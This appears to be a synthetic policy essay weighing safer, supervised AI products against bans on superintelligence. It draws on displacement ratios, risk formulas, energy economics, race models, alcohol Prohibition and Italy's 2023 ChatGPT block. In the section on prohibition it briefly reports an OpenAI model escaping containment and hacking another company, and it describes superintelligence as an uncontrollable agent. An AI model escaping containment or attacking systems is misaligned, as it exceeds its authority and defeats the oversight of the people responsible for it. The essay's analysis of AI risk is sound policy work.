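# Meeting Demand for AI with Safer Substitutes Instead of Bans

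## What it means to meet demand for AI with a safer substitute

Safer substitution aims to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence by supplying a constrained, auditable product in place of a dangerous one. Its supporters note that buyers want AI for particular purposes, such as writing software or designing drugs, and that a less dangerous system might serve many of those purposes nearly as well. If it does, fewer people have a reason to build or use the dangerous kind. The better-known alternative is prohibition. By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the ban to be permanent (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

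Suppose a company leaves an AI programming system running overnight to find faults in its code, write repairs and install them, and nobody checks the work until morning. A government that thinks such systems are too dangerous can ban their sale and use. A supplier can instead offer a safer substitute that reads the same code and writes the same repairs, but can't install anything until an engineer approves it, and keeps a log that an auditor can read. The company loses some time waiting for approval, but the system still does most of the work. It is hard to know how many companies would accept the substitute, and how much safer the world would be if they did.

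### The basic terms

The overnight system is an *AI agent*, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. The version that waits for the engineer is closer to *tool AI*, which is built to answer or assist under human direction, without broad autonomy. The boundary is not sharp, since an engineer who approves every repair without reading it has more or less turned the tool back into an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a stricter design, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

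*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that even picturing an Einstein in every field understates the gap. He thinks of it as closer to the gap between an average human and a mouse or an ant.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or change it without supervision. The term describes how a developer releases a model, not how capable the model is. Open release matters for substitution because anyone with the parameters can remove restrictions on the model. For example, the supplier of the programming system can enforce the approval step while it runs the software on its own machines, but a customer who has a copy of the parameters can delete that step.

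Economists call two products *substitutes* if using more of one means using less of the other, as with butter and margarine, and *complements* if using more of one means using more of the other, as with printers and ink. It isn't obvious whether a restricted AI system would be a substitute for a dangerous one or a complement to it. A firm that gets used to the restricted AI programmer might stop there. Or it might learn to trust AI, reorganise its staff around it, and a year later adopt the version that doesn't need the engineer. The *displacement ratio* measures how many fewer units of the risky product are used for each unit of the safer product. If companies run the restricted system for 1,000 hours and, because of that, run the unrestricted one for 600 fewer hours, the ratio is 0.6. If unrestricted use instead rises by 100 hours as a result, the ratio is −0.1, and the two products are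 complements.

Substitution in AI borrows much from *harm reduction*, the policy of accepting that an activity will continue and trying to make it less harmful. The standard example is giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. A health service can do this without approving of the drugs, and a supplier can likewise sell a restricted AI system while thinking that its customers would be better off with none.

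### Three kinds of demand

People who want AI want different things from it, so a safer substitute may satisfy some of them but not others.

People and firms who want to *use* AI are the most promising case because they mostly care about the output; the company with the faulty code, for example, wants working code. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* lists diagnosing disease, speeding up science and changing education among the benefits AI has already brought, and points out that none of them requires an entity that can outthink humanity. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bourgon, asked why a company that wants to make a trillion dollars would try to build a machine vastly smarter than any human when it doesn't need one to do so.

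Whether a safer substitute can meet demand depends partly on the companies and investors who want to *build* AI, since some of them want the dangerous system itself. Bourgon allowed for some Machiavellian motives, but also thought that the right sort of superintelligence would be a great thing to have one day. In Asia Times, a scientist who signed a 2025 call for a ban described superintelligence as a strategic goal with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment behind it. The forum post *Bounded AI might be viable* argues that the biggest laboratories have no interest in systems that are safe because they are limited, since they think unlimited ones are the best way to get the benefits. Its author hopes that a working alternative would change how the industry sees itself, so that it no longer seems obvious to describe its work as a "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI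 that matches people across the board). That is a conjecture about the industry's ambitions, which a change in what customers buy would not by itself alter.

Builders also have a defensive motive. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A restricted product has trouble meeting this demand, because a defender needs to match the attacker's capabilities and the attacker accepts no restrictions. But this demand also reinforces itself, so there would be less to defend against if fewer people built dangerous systems.

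Governments want power from AI, or at least independence from whoever has it, and an episode from 2026 suggests that a safer substitute can serve that goal badly. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. It later released a scaled-back version to the public, Fable 5, which is a clear example of a safer substitute. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them, as Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Both returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, but any foreign ministry following the episode learned that it can lose access to a product from abroad on another government's orders. The log and the off switch make a supervised system safer, but they are also the parts that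 a government seeking independence least wants someone else to control.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, tries to talk governments out of wanting superintelligence. He agrees with the British government that "AI sovereignty" matters, but argues that a country which lets anyone build an uncontrollable machine has no sovereignty left to protect. That seems right for superintelligence, if it really can't be controlled. The argument is much less persuasive to a government that wants its own cyberweapons, or wants its hospitals to stop depending on a foreign company's servers.

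### An early version of the idea

The forum post *Satisf-AI*, which was on the discussion site LessWrong by May 2022, made the substitution argument in nearly its present form. The writer appears to be harsimony, a pseudonymous contributor who returned to the theme that month in *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*. The post argues that "how do we get what we want from AI in a safe way?" is a better question than the one people in AI safety usually ask, which is how to build safe AI. It reasons that if people could have the benefits of a superintelligence without anyone building one, building one would lose its appeal, companies would face less competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and safety researchers would gain time.

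Harsimony says people want three things from AI. The first is innovation, which the post proposes to supply by automating experiments on a massive scale, with simple algorithms choosing the next experiment and human scientists overseeing the search. The second is getting tasks done, for which the post suggests redesigning jobs until simple machines can do them, as one automated restaurant did. The third is decisions, including both advice and choices made on people's behalf.

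The plan has trouble replacing AI that makes decisions. The post proposes decision markets, in which people bet on how each option would turn out and the prices guide the choice. It also proposes a version with points instead of money for smaller personal matters, and transparent rules of thumb. Harsimony concedes that together these would reduce the need for sophisticated artificial decision-makers but not eliminate it. The concession draws on an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that tools tend to become agents because taking the human out of the loop is profitable. In the programming example, the engineer's approval is the decision, and it is also the slow and expensive part. A competitor who drops it gains the speed and savings that the restricted product gives up.

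Harsimony replies that people can choose which kinds of AI exist, but not whether AI exists. He argues that some level of intelligence must be safe, since insects and ordinary computer programs have something like agency and threaten no one, and that extra complexity costs money that a film-recommendation service has no reason to spend. This early version of the substitute strategy still includes some prohibition, because where strong agents would be profitable, the post calls for taboos against building them, along with institutional policies that steer research towards narrow systems.

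Part of harsimony's May 2022 post has dated. Harsimony reasoned that, since fairly simple models could already do a wide range of tasks, satisfactory AI would not need sophisticated and potentially dangerous agents in the near term. Companies have since built agents from the descendants of those models. Demand for innovation and demand for help with routine tasks, the two that looked easy to meet, now also push developers towards autonomous AI.

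### The case for prohibition

Advocates of a ban see the same commercial pressure and conclude that no product will relieve it. Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the non-profit ControlAI, has repeatedly argued this. In the September 2026 TIME essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) had already applied the phrase to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of containment and hacked another company.

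Miotti gave the reasoning in the treaty essay that June. The leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and are making their systems as autonomous as they can. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is a tool that people use, a superintelligence would be an agent pursuing its own objectives, and nobody knows how to control one. Engineers train these systems on enormous amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that people understand about three percent of how a model works. Research on control is falling further behind. Even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

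Miotti argued in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) that companies will not stop by themselves either, given their current valuations. Ban advocates also have little confidence in the companies' internal safeguards. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. That came just after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models.

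A ban also has to be enforceable, and Miotti thinks that for the moment it would be. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The data centres draw as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists has used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement with verification, whose members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it. Time may be short, because better algorithms and smaller chips could make such projects too small to detect within a few years.

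The nuclear precedent is the weak point in Miotti's argument. Miotti observes that people also thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That is true, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five of them. The world has survived the other four getting the bomb, but by Miotti's own account it might not survive one superintelligence.

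Partly displacing dangerous AI is worthwhile against harms that grow with use, such as fraud or careless agents breaking things, but it does much less to prevent superintelligence. If a safer drug replaces 60 percent of the use of a dangerous one, it prevents roughly 60 percent of the deaths. If a safer AI system leads six of ten companies to give up on superintelligence, the other four can still build it, and only one has to succeed to create the danger. To prevent that, a substitute would have to leave nobody building superintelligence, or delay it long enough for something else to work.

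Supporters of a ban are generally not against AI products. In the interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti spoke of keeping the benefits of AI "as a tool". Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* likewise proposes to close off uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI. Bengio, who offers a substitute of his own, signed the October 2025 statement supporting a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be made safe and the public has accepted it. The disagreement is largely about what would hold back dangerous systems. Ban advocates expect the law to do so while people use AI tools, whereas supporters of substitution expect the tools themselves to draw demand away from those systems. Supporters of substitution also worry about what happens to the demand a ban leaves unmet, a question that the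 economist Alvin Roth has studied in other markets.

### What has to go right

The substitute strategy works only if the restricted programming system prevents more harm by displacing risky use than it causes itself, including harm from customers who would otherwise have used no AI at all. It also has to do better than a ban would. Whether it does depends on how many people would obey a ban and where the others would turn, and the histories of opioids, nicotine and transplant kidneys can help in estimating both.

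Someone then has to build the substitute, and it must be useful as well as safe, or it won't replace anything. Its *safety tax*, the performance, money or time given up to make it safer, must therefore be low enough that buyers will accept it. Some capabilities are too dangerous to put in an ordinary product. For these, the nearest equivalent to a safer substitute is *supervised access*, in which vetted users reach a powerful model through a channel that the supplier logs and can cut off. Supervised access works only if there is little *leakage*, the movement of the product or its users outside the channel.

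Users must switch to the safer substitute, and installing it on their computers doesn't ensure that they will. An employee who finds the approved system slow can open another one in a browser tab. The use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval is called *shadow AI*, and it is use that the substitute has failed to displace.

For substitution to work, companies and governments must also respond by building fewer risky systems. Fewer customers for a risky system should mean less revenue from it, which should make the next one harder to finance. But a company can use the profits from its safe substitutes to fund the superintelligence project they were supposed to replace, and a government that fears a rival's AI may not care what customers buy.

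## When a safer product lowers total risk

Whether a safer product lowers total harm depends on how much less harmful it is than the risky product, and on how much of the risky product it displaces.

### The basic condition

Suppose people use S units of the safer product, and each unit does harm h_s. That adds S × h_s to the total. Suppose each unit also displaces d units of a risky product, each of which would have done harm h_r. That removes S × d × h_r. The change in total harm is

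S × (h_s − d × h_r)

and harm falls only if d, the displacement ratio, is greater than h_s / h_r.

Suppose an hour of the unrestricted overnight programming system does one unit of harm on average, an hour of the restricted version does 0.05, and companies run the restricted version for 1,000 hours. If d is 0.3, the change in harm is 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.3), or −250. Harm falls even though total use rises by 700 hours, because only 300 of the 1,000 hours replace unrestricted use. If d is −0.1, so that the two versions are complements, the change is 1,000 × (0.05 + 0.1), or +150, and there would be less harm without the restricted version.

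With these numbers, the substitute needs to displace only one hour of risky use for every twenty hours of its own. The requirement rises quickly as the substitute becomes more harmful. A restricted system that is half as harmful as the unrestricted one needs a d above 0.5, and at 0.3 it would add 200 units of harm. Nobody has good measurements of h_s and h_r for AI agents, and estimating d requires observing what people stop using, for instance at work. For now, the formula is more useful for working out what a supporter of substitution has to believe than for predicting outcomes.

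The quantities in the formula also affect one another. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in a National Academies report on tobacco, uses a related formula from the drug-policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter, in which total harm equals harm per use times uses per user times the number of users. If a product seems less dangerous, more people may start using it, fewer may quit, and each may use more of it. Similarly, the engineer who approves the AI system's repairs could read them less carefully because the approval step makes the system feel safe, which would raise h_s.

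Cars give some idea of how large such effects are. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to more than cancel the benefit. Later researchers mostly rejected that finding. According to the National Academies chapter, drivers of safer cars do speed more, but fewer people die overall. One study found that air bags cut road deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 percent, even though deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Drivers also don't seem to respond to safety features they can't notice, which is a modest argument for putting an AI system's restrictions in the background where possible. The rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths is more worrying, since a careless AI agent can also hurt people who never chose to use it.

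### How much clean energy has displaced

Energy is a good place to look for a measured value of d because fossil fuels have long had alternatives. In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), the sociologist Richard York followed most of the world's countries from 1960 to 2009 and estimated how much each country's fossil energy use fell when it got more energy from other sources. He allowed for national income and, in some versions of the analysis, for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population. If every new unit of non-fossil energy replaced a unit of fossil energy, d would be 1.

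Each kilowatt-hour of non-fossil electricity displaced only 0.08 to 0.09 kilowatt-hours of fossil electricity, so a country had to generate at least 11 to displace one. For energy of all kinds, d (the amount displaced by each unit of the substitute) was between 0.13 and 0.22. At a d of 0.08, a substitute one-twentieth as harmful would still reduce total harm slightly, but one that was one-tenth as harmful would slightly increase it.

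These numbers are surprisingly low, because a kilowatt-hour from a dam is identical at the socket to one from a coal plant. An AI product that waits for an engineer is a different product from one that doesn't. York attributes the weak displacement partly to existing infrastructure and the political and economic power of the fossil-fuel industry. Nuclear power did somewhat better than hydropower, perhaps because countries build nuclear plants mainly to make electricity, whereas dams also control floods and water crops. Wind, solar and the other small sources displaced nothing measurable, but they made up less than 4 percent of non-fossil energy at the time, so we can't conclude much from that result.

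York's method could understate displacement. If a country's demand for electricity is growing faster than its income would suggest, it will probably build power plants of every kind, so fossil and non-fossil electricity would rise together in the data even if each new dam had replaced some coal. The BBC's report on the study, *Fossil fuels*, suggested that renewables in developing countries may replace nothing because they often supply places that had no grid electricity. That is plausible, but York found no significant difference between richer and poorer countries, or between decades. Sikirica's *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* (2024) covered 146 countries up to 2021 and also found only partial displacement worldwide. Countries in the middle ranks of the world economy displaced more fossil fuel than those at its core.

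York concluded that a direct measure such as a carbon tax would probably cut fossil-fuel use much more effectively than adding alternatives. York told the BBC that "we need actively to suppress fossil fuels if we want to remove them." This counts against the hope that a safer AI product will draw demand away from dangerous systems without help from the law. York also thought that alternatives might displace more fossil fuel where governments were already trying to cut emissions, so the evidence doesn't favour suppression alone.

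### When one dangerous system is enough

The displacement formula adds up harm hour by hour, so it doesn't suit a catastrophe that a single system could cause. Suppose n projects are building such systems, and each independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. Each project has a 1 − p chance of not causing one, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

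| Number of projects | Total risk if p = 5% | Total risk if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% |

If p is 0.1 percent and a safer substitute leads 90 of 100 projects to stop, the total risk falls from 9.5 percent to 1.0 percent. Stopping nine-tenths of the projects therefore removes about nine-tenths of the risk. Harm reduction carries over to AI almost unchanged whenever n × p is well below one, as it is here, because the total risk is then close to n × p and each project that stops lowers it by about the same amount.

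If p is 5 percent, the same 90 departures cut the risk from 99.4 percent to 40.1 percent. That is a larger drop in percentage points and well worth having, but the remaining risk is appalling. The first 50 departures barely help. Most of the benefit comes from persuading the last few projects, which are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

In the earlier example, six of ten companies give up on superintelligence. If p is 5 percent, this lowers the risk from 40.1 percent to 18.5 percent, so partial displacement helps a lot. But someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence might put p at 90 percent, and then the four remaining companies still carry a risk of 99.99 percent. Much of the disagreement about substitutes and bans may be a disagreement about p.

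Even a low p can add up to a high total risk over time. If p is 0.1 percent per year, ten projects running for ten years have the same total risk as 100 projects in the table, 9.5 percent. After fifty years it would be about 39 percent.

The projects are probably not independent. AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in the usual method could affect all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 5 percent chance that the method is flawed in a way that makes every project using it end in catastrophe, and otherwise none does. The total risk is then 5 percent whether there are 100 projects or one. That is far lower than the 99.4 percent for 100 independent projects, but a substitute that displaces 99 of the 100 would not reduce it.

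Not knowing p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent, the total risk for 100 projects is 54.5 percent, the average of the total risks at those two values. Putting the average p, 2.55 percent, into the formula would overstate the total risk as 92.4 percent.

Projects can also affect one another's risks. A company with a rival close behind may skimp on testing, so having fewer projects could lower p for each one that remains. But a safer substitute probably appeals most to cautious developers. If the ten projects that refuse to stop are reckless ones with a p of 20 percent each, the total risk is 89.3 percent, which is not much lower than for 100 projects at 5 percent.

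### Why the direction of research matters

How much a substitute displaces the riskier product depends on how good it is, and that depends on how many people work on improving it. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues modelled this for energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, and scientists choose which to improve.

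The *elasticity of substitution*, ε, measures how readily buyers swap one input for the other. If the clean input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the dirty one, buyers use about ε percent more of it relative to the dirty one. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

A scientist who succeeds makes one kind of machine better and profits from it for one period. So scientists go wherever they expect the larger profit. Leaving aside differences in how hard the research is, the expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

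(p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

where c stands for clean and d for dirty. Here p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who produce it, A is the quality of the existing machines, and α measures how heavily production relies on machines. The price term draws scientists towards the less advanced technology, because its output is scarce and therefore expensive. The labour term is the *market-size effect*, which arises because a better machine earns more when more workers use it. The quality term matters because each improvement builds on earlier ones.

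If the inputs are substitutes, market size and quality outweigh price, so research goes to whichever technology is already ahead. Without intervention, scientists keep improving fossil fuels, which are ahead, until the economy runs into an environmental disaster.

A subsidy for clean research can move scientists to clean technology. Clean machines improve while the subsidy lasts, and once they are good enough, scientists will choose to work on them without it. But preventing a disaster also requires dirty production to stop growing. Progress in clean technology makes the whole economy more productive and makes the dirty input scarcer relative to the clean one, which raises its relative price. Both effects encourage dirty production, while buyers who switch to the clean input discourage it.

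Moving research to clean technology stops dirty production from growing only if ε is at least 1/(1 − α). Acemoglu and colleagues set α at one-third in their worked example, which makes the threshold 1.5. Above it, a temporary subsidy prevents a disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after every scientist has moved to clean research, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the economy can't grow without using more of the dirty input, so the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growing.

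Even above the threshold, the exact value of ε matters a lot. Under the best policy in the worked example, the clean input takes over 90 percent of production within 30 years if ε is 10. If ε is 3, that takes more than a century, even if all research switches immediately. Delay is harmful because the dirty technology's lead grows in the meantime. With ε at 10 and a very low discount rate, waiting ten years lowers welfare as much as a permanent 8.5 percent cut in consumption.

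*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), a review of later work, reports estimates of ε between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy, and above 3 for electricity. These estimates can be consistent with York's tiny displacement ratios, because ε describes how buyers respond when relative prices change, and York studied a period in which most governments did little to make fossil fuels more expensive. People may be quite willing to switch but have no reason to. Acemoglu and colleagues wanted a carbon tax as well as the research subsidy.

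If the economic model carried over to AI, it would favour acting early, because engineers and money would flow to whichever kind of system had the larger market. But two of its assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that progress in one technology does little for the other, as with coal plants and solar panels, whereas the same underlying AI model can run inside a restricted product or an unrestricted agent. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that if knowledge spills over strongly enough, both technologies can keep advancing, and a temporary push might then never give the safer one a lasting lead. The second is that the number of scientists is fixed, so moving them to clean research takes them away from dirty research. An AI company can hire for both, and may use revenue from its safe product to pay for the dangerous one.

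Acemoglu and colleagues also considered research that makes dirty machines pollute less instead of replacing them. Subsidies for this research have to be permanent because it complements the dirty technology. Much work on AI safety is similar, since a technique that makes unsupervised agents somewhat less dangerous also gives companies a reason to keep using them.

A substitute that is only somewhat safer can delay a much safer one. Natural gas emits less carbon than coal, and from about 2009 cheap shale gas replaced coal in many American power stations. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the boom cut emissions from electricity by about 4.5 percent in the short run. But the boom also reduced the incentive to invent renewable energy technology. Renewables fell from 1.9 percent of American patents in 2009 to 0.8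 percent in 2016. In the paper's model, emissions in 2100 are about 30 to 35 percent higher than they would have been without the boom.

The figure for 2100 depends heavily on policy and on the model being right. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the natural gas boom could have made people considerably better off with larger subsidies for green technology and higher carbon taxes. Still, an AI agent with a few restrictions might have an effect like that of natural gas. It could take customers from unrestricted agents this year, but also draw engineers and investment away from something like Scientist AI, which would be safer if it worked.

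### When helping careful developers backfires

Unlike the energy models, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes developers who might give up safety to win a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer with 60 percent of the total performance has a 60 percent chance of winning. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one, as in the formula for n projects.

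The number θ represents the safety tax. If a developer raises performance by 1 percent without spending more on safety, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by about θ percent. A negative θ would mean that better-performing systems were also safer. That might happen where buyers insist on both performance and safety, and Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example. A safer substitute has its best chance in such markets.

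Making computing power more expensive for everyone lowers total risk only if θ is high enough. The threshold is 1 when safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Above 1, extra performance creates danger faster than extra safety work removes it, so total risk falls if everyone buys less. Below 1, a higher price raises total risk because the harm from reduced safety work outweighs the benefit of lower performance.

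Giving cheap computing power to the most safety-minded developer can fail badly. Suppose two developers differ only in how harmful they think a disaster would be. If the more worried one gets a subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts corners to keep up, and the worried developer may not be able to make up for the lost safety. If the less worried one gets the subsidy, its lead lets it spend more on safety, while its cautious rival still won't cut many corners. In one example, the more worried developer thought a disaster would be twice as harmful as the other did, and the subsidy halved the price of computing power. Helping the less worried developer was safer at every value of θ tested. With other settings and a high θ, it was better to help the more worried one.

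The answer also depends on what "safety-minded" means. If a safety-minded developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve, subsidising it works better than subsidising its rival when the rival is complacent enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. This result no longer holds when any developer can cause one.

A large enough subsidy to either developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely. So a government that wants to back a safer developer may have to choose between creating a near-monopoly and doing nothing.

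These results come from a simple model of two developers who know everything about each other and value safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize and more. Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove most of their claims mathematically, so they checked them by computer across many settings. For substitution, the most serious limitation is that no developer can enter or leave the race. Supporters of safer substitutes hope that some developers will leave because they can make a living from customers without winning anything, but the model has no customers.

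### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travellers' questions. The language model sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over the price. The firms can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

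The firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The provider, however, may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every firm, but it bargains with them separately and receives only part of what the work is worth to them. More competition doesn't always help, because it also reduces the profits firms can earn from safer products.

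Tsoy assumes identical firms, perfect enforcement of any rules, and a language model that is useful but doesn't let one firm drive out the others. Extra safety training never makes the product less useful in Tsoy's analysis, so it omits the safety tax that is a major problem for Jensen and colleagues. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes, which firms would probably have much weaker incentives to prevent. A travel agency will pay to avoid its own lawsuits, but it would bear only a tiny share of the losses from a global disaster. The market will therefore probably supply more safety against harms that accumulate than against disasters that a single system could cause.

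In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard never lowers investment in safety, and a strict one raises it. But a strict standard also cuts profits, and if it is too strict, the travel agencies may stop using the language model or its provider may leave the market. The agencies then go back to working without AI, because Tsoy's model includes only one provider. In an actual market, they could switch to a supplier that ignores the standard, in which case the stricter rules would have reduced the regulated product's displacement ratio.

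## What happens to demand after a ban

A ban stops the legal sale of a product, but people may still want it. Some do without it, while others buy it illegally, get it from a country that allows it, or switch to something else. If a government banned the overnight programming system, a company that relied on it might go back to writing repairs by hand, run an unlicensed copy on its own servers, connect to a supplier abroad, or buy the version that waits for an engineer's approval.

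The ban's benefit depends on how many people take each route. Switching isn't always an improvement, since some users of the painkiller OxyContin turned to heroin after its maker made the pills harder to abuse. The harm can also continue if the trade moves abroad, as when patients travel to buy kidneys from desperate sellers.

### Bans and public support

Alvin Roth shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on designing markets. In *Moral Economics*, published in May 2026, he writes about *repugnant transactions*, which some people want to make and others want to stop, usually on moral or religious grounds. For example, California made it a felony to sell horsemeat for people to eat after 60 percent of voters backed a ban in 1998. The meat was safe, and many other Californians would have bought it.

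Roth argues that a ban, like a market, needs social support to work well. In *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, he asks why Americans find it so easy to buy drugs and so hard to hire a hitman, when the law punishes both trades severely. A friend who heard you wanted heroin would be surprised but wouldn't call the police. If you said you wanted someone killed, you might soon be negotiating with an undercover detective. Stanford University's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* cites the book's figures of more than 100,000 opioid overdose deaths a year and about 20,000 murders, almost none of them by hitmen.

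In an interview with the website Thought Economics, Roth added that a drug deal has two consenting parties and a murder has none. Murder for hire is an exception, since both the buyer and the killer are willing, but it also has a victim with every reason to call the police, and nearly everyone takes the victim's side. A company that buys an AI agent seems to be making an ordinary purchase. If Miotti is right about superintelligence, the rest of humanity is in the victim's position, but that helps enforce a ban only if people believe it. Roth did not make this comparison with AI. When the interviewer asked about AI, Roth expected new matching markets and new arguments about which decisions to leave to machines, and did not discuss banning it.

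Where a ban has weak support, Roth expects it to produce a black market or send buyers elsewhere. Rich people can go elsewhere more easily. France and Spain ban surrogacy, which stops their poorer citizens from hiring a surrogate but not those who can afford to hire one in California.

Roth doesn't conclude that governments should legalise everything. Portugal decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2001, Oregon followed in 2020 and British Columbia in 2023. By 2024 all three were revising or reversing the policy, because drug use had become very public and addicts could find drugs much more easily than treatment.

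Legal products can also take a long time to win customers back from a black market. In The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), Roth recalled the illegal lottery that flourished in Harlem when he arrived at Columbia University in 1968. New York State had just started a legal lottery, but Roth thinks it assigned each player a number, and people like to pick their own, as the illegal lottery allowed. The illegal operators could also prove they weren't cheating, because they took the winning number from the last four digits of a racecourse's published daily takings. If a ban drives AI users to a black market before a good substitute exists, the substitute may later have to compete with a well-designed illegal product.

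### Drinking under Prohibition

The United States outlawed the sale of most alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then climbed over several years to 60 or 70 percent. It barely changed right after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its level before Prohibition. The recovery may have been slow because Prohibition had changed people's habits, or because the Depression had left them with less money for drink.

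On these numbers, people drank about a third less even when Prohibition was working badly. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission that found a large early fall in problem drinking, fewer deaths from cirrhosis and fewer arrests for public drunkenness. The same commission thought that many Americans experienced Prohibition as an intolerable loss of freedom, and Americans eventually voted it out.

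Miron's later work is less favourable. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition might even have increased drinking. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimated that national Prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent, while state bans had very little effect, perhaps because drinkers could bring in alcohol from neighbouring states. Cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, so a simple comparison with earlier years overstates Prohibition's effect.

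Prohibition also made drinking more dangerous. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, bootleggers sold adulterated and even poisonous alcohol, and Roth blames the law for the growth of organised crime. If people drink 65 percent as much as before, total harm rises once the average drink does about 54 percent more harm, including harm from related crime. If they drink only 30 percent as much, the average drink has to become more than three times as harmful. The harm per drink could therefore increase much more in Prohibition's early years than in its later ones before total harm rose above its level before the ban.

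Prohibition's effect on drinking may have weakened partly because smuggling was cheap. Miron suggests that black-market suppliers could evade regulations and taxes at little cost, so prices may not have risen much. People could also make gin at home.

A ban on dangerous AI could still be useful even if its effect faded in the same way. It would be a poor permanent solution, but a few years with far fewer projects might give researchers time to find a better one.

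### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The best natural experiment on banning the use of AI took place in Italy in the spring of 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off users in Italy at the end of March and restored access four weeks later, after answering the authority's concerns.

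Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. For two business days after the ban, Italian programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile were less likely to publish a release, a version of some software that is ready for others to install. Their chance of doing so on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4 percent, and then recovered. The paper reported this as a drop of about 50 percent in Italian output, but these programmers' broader output didn't change significantly, and those who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

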